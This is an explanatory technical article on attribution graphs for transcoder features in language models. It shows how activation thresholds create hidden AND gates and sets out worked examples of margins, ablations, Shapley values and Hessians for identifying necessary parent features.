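# Hidden AND gates in attribution graphs: transcoder features that fire only when several inputs are present

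## How an attribution graph describes a transcoder feature

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model computes its output for one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, internal units that tend to fire on something a person can name, such as Polish surnames or the state of Texas. The other nodes represent the words of the prompt, the candidate next words, and the part of the computation that the features don't capture. The number on each edge is the amount that one node adds to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, draw these graphs to learn why a model produced one word rather than another.

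A transcoder feature fires only when its total input exceeds a threshold, so it can need several inputs at once and stay inactive if any one of them is missing. The feature and those inputs then form an AND gate. The gate is hidden because no node or edge in the attribution graph marks it. The edges show only each input's share of the total, such as 60 per cent from one and 40 per cent from another, even when the feature needs both. Little published research treats these gates directly, but much of what we can say about them follows from the exact definitions of a feature, an edge and a threshold.

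### From neurons to transcoder features

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. The layers then change this vector by adding to it. In a notation simplified from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, layer $\ell$ does two things at each token position:

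$$x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} = x_{\text{pre}}^{\ell} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{attn}^{\ell}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{\ell+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell}).$$

The attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on a single position. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Because components only add to the stream, its value at any depth equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components at that position. This is why an attribution graph has additive edges.

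Individual neurons make poor nodes for an attribution graph. A single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated concepts, probably because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Neurons are also so rarely exactly zero that it is hard to tell when one is active. Researchers first turned to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are often interpretable, but each one usually mixes many neurons. Tracing one direction's influence on another across an MLP therefore requires accounting for all those neurons and their separate nonlinearities.

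Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders in place of the MLP in 2024, and so did *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024).

 Dunefsky and colleagues credit still earlier authors with proposing the idea without exploring it. A transcoder takes the same input as the MLP and learns to reproduce the MLP's output, under a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero. For an MLP input $x$ it computes

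$$a = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + \beta_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + \beta_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each feature has an encoder direction $e$, which is one row of the encoder matrix, and a decoder direction $d$, which is one column of the decoder matrix. The dot product $e \cdot x$ measures how much of the direction $e$ the residual stream $x$ contains. Adding the feature's encoder bias $\beta$ gives the pre-activation, $h = e \cdot x + \beta$. The activation function $f$ turns $h$ into the activation $a = f(h)$, and the feature adds $a$ times $d$ to the reconstructed output.

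A feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, provides an example of an encoder direction. Dunefsky and colleagues took the direction's dot product with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish. In a blind comparison on another model, they judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. With samples this small, the result supports little more than the claim that the two kinds of features are equally interpretable.

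The transcoder just described is a per-layer transcoder: it imitates one MLP and writes only to that MLP's output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper that gave attribution graphs their present form, prefer a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder direction for its own layer and for every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ therefore sums over the features of all layers up to $\ell$:

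$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

This shortens the circuits, since one feature can replace similar features in several layers. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT, trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features. Only about a hundred are active at any one token position, and this sparsity is needed to keep the graph a manageable size.

### ReLU and JumpReLU

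The function $f$ decides whether a feature fires. The simpler of the two common choices is the rectified linear unit:

$$\text{ReLU}(h) = \max(0, h).$$

The threshold $\theta$ is zero, and above it the activation grows continuously from 0. For example, a pre-activation of 1.9 gives an activation of 1.9, and a pre-activation of −0.5 gives 0.

JumpReLU has a threshold of its own for each feature, which training sets:

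$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(h) = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } h > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\theta = 2$, a pre-activation of 1.9 gives an output of 0, and a pre-activation of 2.1 gives 2.1. Above the threshold, the output equals $h$, so it jumps from 0 to about $\theta$ when $h$ crosses $\theta$.

A transcoder feature fires when $e \cdot x$ exceeds $\theta - \beta$, its threshold minus its encoder bias. A ReLU feature has a threshold of zero, so with a bias of −2 it fires only when $e \cdot x$ exceeds 2, as does a JumpReLU feature with no bias and $\theta = 2$. The two differ in how strongly they fire. At $e \cdot x = 2.1$, the ReLU feature has an activation of 0.1 and the JumpReLU feature has an activation of 2.1. Looking for gates in a ReLU transcoder therefore requires its biases, just as looking for them in a JumpReLU transcoder requires its thresholds.

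Both ReLU and JumpReLU transcoders are in use. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for attribution graphs, and list the transcoders available for it. The per-layer set for Google's Gemma-2 (2B) uses JumpReLU. The per-layer sets for Llama-3.2 (1B) and the Qwen-3 models use ReLU, as do the CLTs for Gemma-2 and Llama. Some sparse dictionaries use a third function, Top-k, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and zeroes the rest. Its cut-off depends on the other features' pre-activations, so it has no fixed $\theta$, and the fixed-threshold arithmetic does not apply to it directly.

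### The local replacement model

Replacing the MLPs with transcoders changes the model. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Reconstruction errors in one layer disturb the input of the next and compound. Explaining what the original model did on a given prompt therefore requires a version that agrees with it exactly on that prompt, which Ameisen and colleagues call the local replacement model.

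Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, lay out the construction. It starts from a run of the original model on the prompt. At every layer and token position, the transcoder replaces the MLP, and an error term makes up the difference between what the MLP actually put out and what the transcoder reconstructs:

$$\text{error} = y - \hat{y}.$$

Adding the error terms gives the residual stream the same value everywhere as in the original run. Each term is a fixed vector specific to this prompt. In the graph it becomes an error node, which sends edges to later nodes but receives none, because the transcoder doesn't explain where the error came from.

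The two sources of nonlinearity outside the features are attention patterns and normalisation. An attention head's pattern is a set of weights that determine how much it takes from each earlier position, and these weights depend nonlinearly on the residual stream. The normalisation steps divide the stream by a measure of its size. Hanna and Ameisen fix the attention patterns and the divisors at their values from the original run. This makes both operations linear, because a head with a fixed pattern only takes a weighted sum of earlier vectors and multiplies it by a constant matrix, and normalisation only divides by a constant.

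Ameisen and colleagues write that, after these steps, the only nonlinearities left in the local replacement model are those that act on feature pre-activations. Any switching behaviour in that model, including an AND gate, therefore occurs inside its features.

Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph leaves out how they arise. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show that an attention head looked back to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Attention scores depend on products of pairs of features, so they can easily encode a condition that requires two features together. Such a condition would be a conjunction in the model without being a gate in any transcoder feature, and an attribution graph with frozen attention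 cannot contain it.

### The edge formula

The nodes of the finished graph are the active features (each at a particular token position), the token embeddings, the error nodes, and the logits, which are the model's scores for possible next tokens. For a parent feature $s$ and a child feature $t$, Ameisen and colleagues define the edge weight as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the parent's activation on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the linear weight between the two features in the local replacement model.

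The simplest case is a pair of per-layer features at the same token position, connected through the residual stream alone. Here $w$ is the dot product of the parent's decoder direction and the child's encoder direction, as Dunefsky and colleagues derived. It measures how far what one feature writes lies along what the other reads. It depends only on the trained weights, so it stays the same from prompt to prompt, while the activation varies. In the general case the parent's output may also travel through attention heads, and a CLT parent writes at several layers:

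$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\; e_t.$$

The matrix $J$ collects all the linear routes from the parent's position and output layer to the child's position and input layer, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. It leaves out routes through other features, since the graph represents those as chains of edges. Embeddings and error nodes have no activation to multiply by, so their vectors replace $a_s d_s$ in the formula. One backward pass from the child's encoder direction computes all the edges into that child.

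Ameisen and colleagues then state the property on which the rest depends: the pre-activation of a feature is "simply the sum of its incoming edges". Their formula as printed sums the weights $w$, but the sentence and the definition of an edge require the products $A$:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}.$$

This equality holds for the pre-activation. The activation function comes afterwards, and the graph has no separate node or edge for it. Ameisen and colleagues specify in a note that the linear quantity is strictly the pre-activation, but descriptions of the method are often less precise. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, write that a feature's activation is linear in the activations of earlier nodes, which stops being true once a change pushes an active feature below its threshold.

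Ge and colleagues had made the same point explicitly a year earlier. In their graphs, a node's activation is the ReLU of its summed inputs. The effect of one active feature on the next is linear, but effects over more than one step may not be, because the ReLU inside each node can stop a feature from passing anything on. Because $w$ is constant, they expected that if a feature's main contributor is active again on another prompt, the feature will largely fire again too, unless new negative inputs have appeared. The formula allows another exception, since the main contributor may be active without the smaller ones, and the sum may then fall short of the threshold even with no negative inputs.

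### What a saved graph contains

The sum of the edges equals the pre-activation only if every part of the pre-activation has a node. The encoder formula that Ameisen and colleagues give for their CLT has no bias, so the CLT as described needs no node for an encoder bias. Hanna and colleagues do include an encoder bias in their general formula for the transcoders that circuit-tracer handles. They describe the library's graph as containing a matrix of direct effects between input, feature, error and logit nodes. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0 likewise lists non-zero features, error nodes and input tokens as the sources of edges. Neither description includes a node for biases or an entry for thresholds.

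It follows from the definitions that the edges of such a graph can fall short of the pre-activation by a constant. The child's own encoder bias belongs to it. So do the decoder biases of earlier transcoders, which enter the residual stream as part of each reconstruction and therefore appear neither in a feature's edge nor in an error node. Writing $c$ for all these constants together,

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t} + c_t.$$

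Suppose a JumpReLU feature with $\theta = 2$ has four incoming edges. One parent has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, which gives an edge of 1.5. Another has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6, which gives 1.2. The token embedding contributes 0.4 and an error node −0.3, so the edges sum to 2.8. If $c$ is −0.5, the pre-activation $h$ is 2.3, which is above the threshold, so the feature fires with an activation of 2.3. The margin $h - \theta$, which measures how close the feature came to staying off, is 0.3. Someone with only the edges would overestimate the pre-activation by 0.5 and could not calculate the margin.

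When a feature is active, ReLU and JumpReLU both pass $h$ through unchanged, so the activation equals the pre-activation. The constant $c$ is therefore the activation minus the sum of the edges, here 2.3 − 2.8 = −0.5. The library can return the activations for any prompt. An activation of 2.3 doesn't determine the threshold, because any $\theta$ below 2.3 is compatible with it. The threshold is zero by definition for a ReLU transcoder and is stored in the transcoder's parameters for a JumpReLU transcoder.

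This calculation needs the complete set of edges. By default, circuit-tracer keeps at most 7,500 feature nodes, and when a prompt activates more than that, the sum lacks the edges from the omitted features. The graphs people view have usually also been pruned to remove nodes and edges with little influence on the output. In either case, subtracting the remaining edges from the activation gives the constant plus the contributions of the missing parents. Inactive features have no node. If the threshold in the example were 2.5, the same four inputs would leave the feature at zero, and it would not appear in the graph.

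## How a threshold makes two added inputs jointly necessary

Whether an active feature can do without one of its inputs depends on its margin, $m = h - \theta$.

A feature with a pre-activation of 1.4 and a threshold of 1.0 has a margin of 0.4. It still fires if its pre-activation falls by 0.3, but stops if it falls by 0.5. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) uses "margin" in the same sense for sparse autoencoders. A ReLU feature has a threshold of zero, so its margin is its pre-activation.

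A feature with a margin of exactly zero is off, so a loss of exactly 0.4 is enough to switch the example off.

### The condition for an AND gate

Take a child with two parents, whose edge weights are $A_1$ and $A_2$. Everything else in the child's pre-activation goes into the background $b$, which includes biases, error nodes and the edges from all other parents. Then

$$h = b + A_1 + A_2.$$

Removing parent 1 leaves $b + A_2$, and removing parent 2 leaves $b + A_1$. The child and its parents form an AND gate when neither of these sums exceeds the threshold but the full sum does:

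$$b + A_1 \le \theta, \qquad b + A_2 \le \theta, \qquad b + A_1 + A_2 > \theta.$$

If the child is active, the conditions have a shorter form. Since $b + A_2$ equals $h - A_1$, the child switches off without parent 1 when $h - A_1 \le \theta$. Rearranging gives $A_1 \ge h - \theta$, and the right-hand side is the margin. The same steps for parent 2 give $A_2 \ge m$. An active child is therefore an AND gate exactly when

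$$A_1 \ge m \quad \text{and} \quad A_2 \ge m.$$

This result follows from the definitions, so it needs no experiment. It does assume that removing one parent doesn't change the other parent or the background. If parent 1 also feeds parent 2, or reaches the child through a third feature, removing it changes the child's pre-activation by an amount different from its edge weight.

Both edges of a gate must be positive, because each must be at least as large as the margin, which is positive. The background alone also cannot fire the child, because $b$ is smaller than $b + A_1$, which is already below the threshold.

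Whether there is a gate depends on the smaller edge. For fixed inputs, the gate exists for every $\theta$ from the background plus the larger edge up to, but not including, the background plus both edges. This range is as wide as the smaller edge. Two equal edges give the widest range, but a very unequal pair can also form a gate. With edges of 1.35 and 0.05 and a margin of 0.03, both parents are necessary, although one supplies less than 4 per cent of their combined input.

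### One set of edges, three thresholds

Suppose that a child has no background input and receives 0.9 from a feature for Texas and 0.5 from a feature for capital cities. The features and numbers are invented. The pre-activation is 1.4. If the child uses JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.0, 0.7 or 0.3, its activation depends on its parents as follows:

| Threshold | Margin | Both parents | Texas alone | Capital alone | Neither | Necessary parents |
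|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Texas and capital |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | Texas |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | none |

With the threshold at 1.0, both edges are larger than the margin of 0.4, so the child fires only when both parents are active. It might be a feature for Austin that fires only when a text mentions both Texas and capital cities. With the threshold at 0.7, the Texas parent can activate the child alone, while the capital parent can only make it fire more strongly. With the threshold at 0.3, either parent is enough, so in on-off terms the child is an OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) builds circuits from three basic types of logic, including AND and OR gates.

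The child detects something different in each of these three cases, but on the prompt where both parents are active, the edges are 0.9 and 0.5 and the activation is 1.4 in all three. The edges therefore can't be used to distinguish the cases, and for a JumpReLU child, the activation can't either.

In a ReLU child, a negative background takes the place of the threshold. With backgrounds of −1.0, −0.7 and −0.3 and the same two edges, the child's activation is:

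| Background | Margin | Both parents | Texas alone | Capital alone | Neither | Necessary parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Texas and capital |
| −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Texas |
| −0.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | none |

With a ReLU, the margins and the necessary parents are the same as before, but the activation equals the margin. A researcher can therefore tell which parents are necessary by comparing each edge with the child's activation. If the activation is 0.4 and the two edges are 0.9 and 0.5, both parents are necessary, because each edge is larger than the activation.

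*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains the difference. A ReLU feature fires when its pre-activation exceeds a threshold, and its activation is the amount by which it exceeds that threshold. Raising the threshold to keep out noise therefore also shrinks the activation on inputs that the feature should represent. A JumpReLU feature can have a high threshold and still output its full pre-activation when it fires. This helps the feature reconstruct the model accurately, but its activation no longer equals the margin above the threshold.

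Removing a parent also affects ReLU and JumpReLU children differently. When a ReLU child loses a positive parent, its activation falls by the edge weight or the margin, whichever is smaller. At a background of −1.0, it falls by 0.4, which is less than either edge weight. When a JumpReLU child loses a positive parent, its activation falls by the edge weight if the child stays on and drops to zero if it switches off. At a threshold of 1.0, removing the capital parent lowers the activation by 1.4, nearly three times that parent's edge weight. For a necessary parent, the effect of removal is therefore at most the edge weight in a ReLU transcoder and at least the edge weight in a JumpReLU transcoder, provided the rest of the JumpReLU child's input is not negative.

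### Edges, ablations, Shapley values and the interaction

The JumpReLU child has a threshold of 1.0 and an activation of 1.4, which the edge weights divide into 64 per cent for Texas and 36 per cent for capital. These shares accurately describe where the pre-activation came from, but they wrongly suggest that the child would keep about a third of its activation without the Texas parent. It would keep none, because the capital parent's contribution alone is below the threshold.

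Ablating only the Texas parent leaves a pre-activation of 0.5, and ablating only the capital parent leaves 0.9. Both are below the threshold, so either ablation reduces the activation from 1.4 to 0. The two effects add up to 2.8, twice the activation.

The sum is too large because each ablation starts from the state in which both parents are present. Once one parent is gone, the child is already off, and removing the other has no further effect. To make this exact, write $a_{12}$ for the child's activation with both parents, $a_1$ and $a_2$ for its activation with only one of them, and $a_0$ for its activation with neither. The interaction is

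$$I = a_{12} - a_1 - a_2 + a_0.$$

It measures how much the parents produce together beyond the sum of what each adds alone. For the gate, $I = 1.4 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1.4$, so the entire activation is due to the combination. The effects of the two single ablations are $a_{12} - a_2$ and $a_{12} - a_1$. Adding them and rearranging gives

$$(a_{12} - a_2) + (a_{12} - a_1) = (a_{12} - a_0) + I.$$

The first term on the right is the total effect of removing both parents. The effects of the two single ablations add up to more than this total by the size of the interaction, because each effect includes the full interaction.

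The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint product among its contributors, counts the interaction only once. To compute it, we add the parents one at a time, record how much each raises the activation, and average over all possible orders. If Texas comes first, it adds 0 and capital then adds 1.4. If capital comes first, the amounts are reversed, so each parent has a Shapley value of 0.7. In general, the value for each of two parents is what it adds alone plus half the interaction. Two parents require only four activations, but that number doubles with each additional parent. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, note that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

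For all three JumpReLU thresholds, with the number for Texas before the number for capital, the results are:

| Threshold | Edge weights | Loss when ablated | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9, 0.5 | 1.4, 1.4 | 0.7, 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.9, 0.5 | 1.4, 0.5 | 1.15, 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0 |

The edge weights agree with the other accounts only at a threshold of 0.3, where neither parent is necessary. Shapley values change with the threshold, but they are not enough to identify an AND gate. A child with edges of 0.7 and 0.7, no background and a threshold of 0.3 also has Shapley values of 0.7 and 0.7, although either parent alone is enough to make it fire.

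A positive interaction is not enough to identify a gate either. At a threshold of 0.7 the interaction is 0.5, although the child can fire without the capital parent. The interactions in the ReLU examples are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, and the real gate does not have the largest one. It is, however, the only example in which the interaction equals the whole activation. For any two positive edges, this equality means that the child fires only when both parents are present. The interaction equals $a_{12}$ only if $a_1 + a_2 = a_0$. Adding a positive parent never lowers the activation, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ are each at least $a_0$. Since ReLU activations cannot be negative, all three must be zero.

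Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, give a general argument against summarising how inputs cooperate in one signed number. They measure how much adding an input improves a model's predictions when different sets of other inputs are present. The smallest gain is the input's unique contribution. Redundancy is the gain from the input alone minus the smallest gain, and synergy is the largest gain minus the gain from the input alone. Applying the same subtractions to the child's activation instead of prediction error gives each parent of the gate a unique contribution of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1.4. At a threshold of 0.7, the Texas parent has a unique contribution of 0.9 and a synergy of 0.5, while the capital parent has only a synergy of 0.5. These three quantities separate the two cases more clearly than the interaction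 does.

Aghilar and colleagues' formal proof uses three inputs whose output depends on whether an odd number of them are on. Some standard interaction scores then give zero for every pair, even though every input matters. A single transcoder feature cannot compute such a function. Even with two parents, it cannot fire for each parent alone and stay off for both and for neither, which is the XOR function. The pre-activations with one parent add up to the same total as the pre-activations with both and with neither:

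$$h_1 + h_2 = h_{12} + h_0.$$

If $h_1$ and $h_2$ both exceed the threshold, at least one term on the right must also exceed it. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint and use it to explain the intermediate features in a model's circuit for addition. The proof by Aghilar and colleagues therefore applies to networks of several features, but their advice to examine each parent's gain in different contexts is also useful for a single child.

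### When the interaction is negative

For a ReLU child, two positive parents can never have a negative interaction. To see why, rewrite the interaction as a difference between two gains:

$$I = (a_{12} - a_1) - (a_2 - a_0).$$

The first bracket is what parent 2 adds when parent 1 is present, and the second is what it adds when parent 1 is absent. ReLU has slope 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so its slope never decreases as the pre-activation rises. A positive input therefore adds at least as much when the pre-activation starts higher, and the difference between the brackets cannot be negative.

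If one edge is positive and the other negative, the argument reverses, and the interaction cannot be positive. For example, a ReLU child with no background and edges of 1 and −1 has an activation of 1 when only the positive parent is present and 0 in every other case, so the interaction is −1. A negative interaction in a ReLU transcoder therefore indicates that one parent excites the child and the other suppresses it.

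A JumpReLU child can have a negative interaction with two positive parents. Let the background be 0.5, the threshold 1.0 and both edges 0.6. With both parents the pre-activation is 1.7, and with either alone it is 1.1. All of these exceed the threshold. With neither parent the pre-activation is 0.5, which leaves the child off. The interaction is

$$I = 1.7 - 1.1 - 1.1 + 0 = -0.5.$$

The jump in the activation function is responsible. JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a step of height $\theta$:

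$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(h) = \text{ReLU}(h - \theta) + \theta \cdot \mathbf{1}[h > \theta],$$

where the last factor is 1 when the child is on and 0 when it is off. The interaction is likewise the sum of a ReLU part and a step part. In the example, the ReLU part is 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.5. Each parent alone is enough to trigger the full step of 1.0, but together they trigger it only once, so the step part is 1.0 − 1.0 − 1.0 + 0 = −1.0. The sum is −0.5.

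The step part depends only on which parents are enough to fire the child. It is $+\theta$ for an AND gate, 0 if exactly one parent is necessary or the background alone fires the child, and $-\theta$ if either parent is enough but the background is not. In the three-threshold example, the ReLU parts are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, as in the ReLU version, and the step parts are 1.0, 0 and −0.3, so the interactions are 1.4, 0.5 and 0.

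An interaction of zero is hard to interpret in a JumpReLU transcoder because children that depend on their parents in different ways can both produce it. At a threshold of 0.3, the child fires only if at least one of its two parents is present, and its interaction is zero because the ReLU part and the step cancel out. A child whose background alone exceeds the threshold fires without either parent, and its interaction is also zero because its activation is additive throughout.

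When the interaction is negative, single ablations instead understate each parent's importance, because the other parent is enough to keep the child active. For the child with edges of 0.6 and 0.6, removing either parent lowers the activation from 1.7 to 1.1, a loss of 0.6. The two losses add up to 1.2, but removing both parents lowers the activation by 1.7.

### Why the second derivative misses the gate

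A common way to look for interactions in a neural network is to compute second derivatives, which together form the Hessian matrix. The mixed second derivative with respect to two inputs shows whether a small change in one alters the effect of a small change in the other. Computing the Hessian requires no ablations, unlike computing the interaction, so it would be convenient if the Hessian could find AND gates from the prompt alone.

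It cannot, because a transcoder feature is linear on each side of its threshold. While the child is on, its activation is $b + A_1 + A_2$. A small increase in $A_1$ raises the activation by the same amount, whatever the value of $A_2$. While the child is off, small changes have no effect at all. In both cases

$$\frac{\partial^2 a}{\partial A_1\, \partial A_2} = 0.$$

The only exception is a pre-activation exactly at the threshold, where the derivative does not exist. The mixed second derivative is therefore zero for the Texas and capital parents at thresholds of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. For a related reason, predictions based on first derivatives fail when a change switches a feature on or off. Li has measured the resulting errors.

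The same difficulty affects whole networks built from ReLUs. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SmoothHess* that the Hessian of such a network is zero almost everywhere. Averaging the Hessian over random points near the input therefore also gives zero. Janizek and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that computes XOR. Its output depends entirely on how its two inputs combine, but the output is flat around all four input combinations, so the Hessian is zero at each of them and shows no interaction.

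The interaction can be seen on a plot with $A_1$ on the horizontal axis and $A_2$ on the vertical axis, where the four combinations of present and absent parents are the corners of a rectangle. For a smooth function, the interaction equals the integral of the mixed second derivative over this rectangle. For a ReLU child, all the curvature lies on the line where the pre-activation equals the threshold, which is $A_1 + A_2 = 1$ when the background is −1.0. This line crosses the rectangle from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), and the horizontal distance between those points, 0.4, equals the interaction. The prompt is at the corner (0.9, 0.5), away from the line, so only a change large enough to reach the line, such as removing either parent, can reveal the interaction.

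Researchers who want to keep using second derivatives have to smooth the network first. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, which rounds off ReLU's corner, and add up second derivatives along a path from a baseline input to the real one. On their XOR network, this recovers the negative interaction between the two inputs. Torop and colleagues instead average the network's output over Gaussian noise in the input and take the Hessian of the average, which they can estimate from first derivatives alone. Smoothing remains standard. For example, *H-Sets* (2026), a method for finding interactions in image classifiers, also replaces ReLU with a smooth function before computing its Hessians.

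For a single ReLU child we can work out what Gaussian smoothing would find. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in the child's pre-activation, and let $\varphi$ be the density of the standard normal distribution. The mixed second derivative of the smoothed activation is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right).$$

For the gate with a margin of 0.4, noise of 0.1 gives about 0.001, and noise of 0.4 gives about 0.6. The method detects the threshold only if the noise often reaches it. Even then, the result depends on the margin, not the edges, so it cannot show whether either parent is large enough to be necessary.

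Smoothing can give the wrong sign for a JumpReLU child. The step adds a second term, and the derivative becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\theta m}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With a threshold of 1.0, a margin of 0.4 and noise of 0.4, this is about −0.9, while the interaction between the two parents is +1.4. The smoothed activation rises steeply around the threshold and then levels off, and the prompt lies where it is levelling off. The sign becomes positive when the noise exceeds about 0.63. Torop and colleagues' method of estimating the Hessian from first derivatives would not reveal this change of sign. Their proof covers only functions without jumps, and the first derivative of JumpReLU is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, the same as for a ReLU shifted to that threshold.

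Choosing a suitable amount of noise therefore requires knowing the margin at least roughly. Someone who knows the margin can compare it directly with the two edge weights and doesn't need the Hessian.

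## Finding the necessary parents from the pre-activation margin

A child in a real attribution graph can have thousands of parents. The comparison between edge and margin still works, because removing a group $R$ of parents lowers the child's pre-activation by the sum of their edges. An active child switches off exactly when

$$\sum_{s \in R} A_s \ge m.$$

A parent that satisfies this condition by itself is necessary. Like the two-parent condition, this rule follows from the definitions. It covers only what each parent adds directly to the child.

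### The procedure

For an active child, the test has five steps:

1. Take every edge into the child from the unpruned graph, including the edges from token embeddings and error nodes.
2. Add the biases, which have no node. The result is the pre-activation $h$, which should match the activation that the software reports for the child.
3. Look up the threshold $\theta$ and subtract it from $h$ to get the margin $m$.
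4. Mark every parent whose edge is at least $m$ as necessary.
5. Among the other parents, look for groups whose edges add up to at least $m$.

The graph has to be unpruned because pruning ignores thresholds. Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm scores an edge by its share of the child's total absolute input, multiplied by the child's influence on the logits. It can therefore remove a small edge into a child with a tiny margin, even though the child depends on that edge. The default settings keep only about one edge in 500. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead drops every edge below a fixed size. If that size is smaller than the margin, the pruned graph keeps all the necessary parents, but the dropped edges can still matter in combination. A hundred edges of 0.01 add up to 1.0, which could easily decide whether the child fires.

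Part of the test can still be done with only a pruned graph. An active child's margin is its activation minus its threshold, so calculating it requires no edges. Any parent whose surviving edge is at least as large as the margin is necessary. Pruning may have removed other necessary parents.

No published tool appears to apply this test. Hanna and colleagues describe circuit-tracer's functions for attribution, visualisation and intervention, which supply the edges and activations but leave the comparison to the user. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents another attribution-graph library, follows Ameisen and colleagues' definition of an edge, but its printed formula multiplies only a decoder vector, a Jacobian and an encoder vector, with no separate factor for the parent's activation. The library's edges are comparable with the margin only if they include that activation, so users should check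 this first.

The closest published method is the margin graph that Li proposes for sparse autoencoders. It predicts how an ablation changes every pre-activation in the next layer, then recomputes which features are on. For a JumpReLU child that loses one parent, this means comparing the parent's edge with the child's margin.

### A worked example

Suppose a JumpReLU child has a threshold of 2.0 and an encoder bias of −0.3. It has four parents, P1 to P4, with edges of 1.2, 0.8, 0.45 and 0.15, and an error node E that contributes 0.2. These five contributions add up to 2.8. Adding the bias gives a pre-activation of 2.5, which is above the threshold by a margin of 0.5. The last column of the table shows the result for a higher threshold.

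| Input | Edge | Pre-activation without it | Necessary at θ = 2.0 | Necessary at θ = 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | yes | yes |
| P2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | yes | yes |
| P3 | 0.45 | 2.05 | no | yes |
| P4 | 0.15 | 2.35 | no | yes |
| E | 0.2 | 2.3 | no | yes |

At a threshold of 2.0, P1 and P2 are necessary. They form an AND gate, but they can't fire the child by themselves. Together with the bias they supply only 1.7, so the child needs more than 0.3 from the other inputs. P3 supplies 0.45, which is enough. P4 and E supply 0.35 between them, which is also enough, although neither would do alone. The full condition for the child to fire is therefore

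$$\text{P1 and P2 and (P3 or (P4 and E))}.$$

Step 5 also gives the part in brackets, by checking which pairs of inputs the child can lose. The edges from P3 and P4 add up to 0.6, and those from P3 and E add up to 0.65. Both sums exceed the margin of 0.5, so losing either pair switches the child off. The edges from P4 and E add up to only 0.35, so the child stays on if it loses both.

The error node makes this condition hard to interpret, because E doesn't stand for anything a person can name. E also receives no edges, so we could count it as background, along with the bias. P1, P2 and the background then supply 1.9, and either P3 or P4 is enough to fire the child, so the condition becomes "P1 and P2 and (P3 or P4)". The necessary parents are the same under both treatments, but P4's role differs, so a description of the gate should state which treatment it uses.

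### Minimal sufficient sets and k-of-n gates

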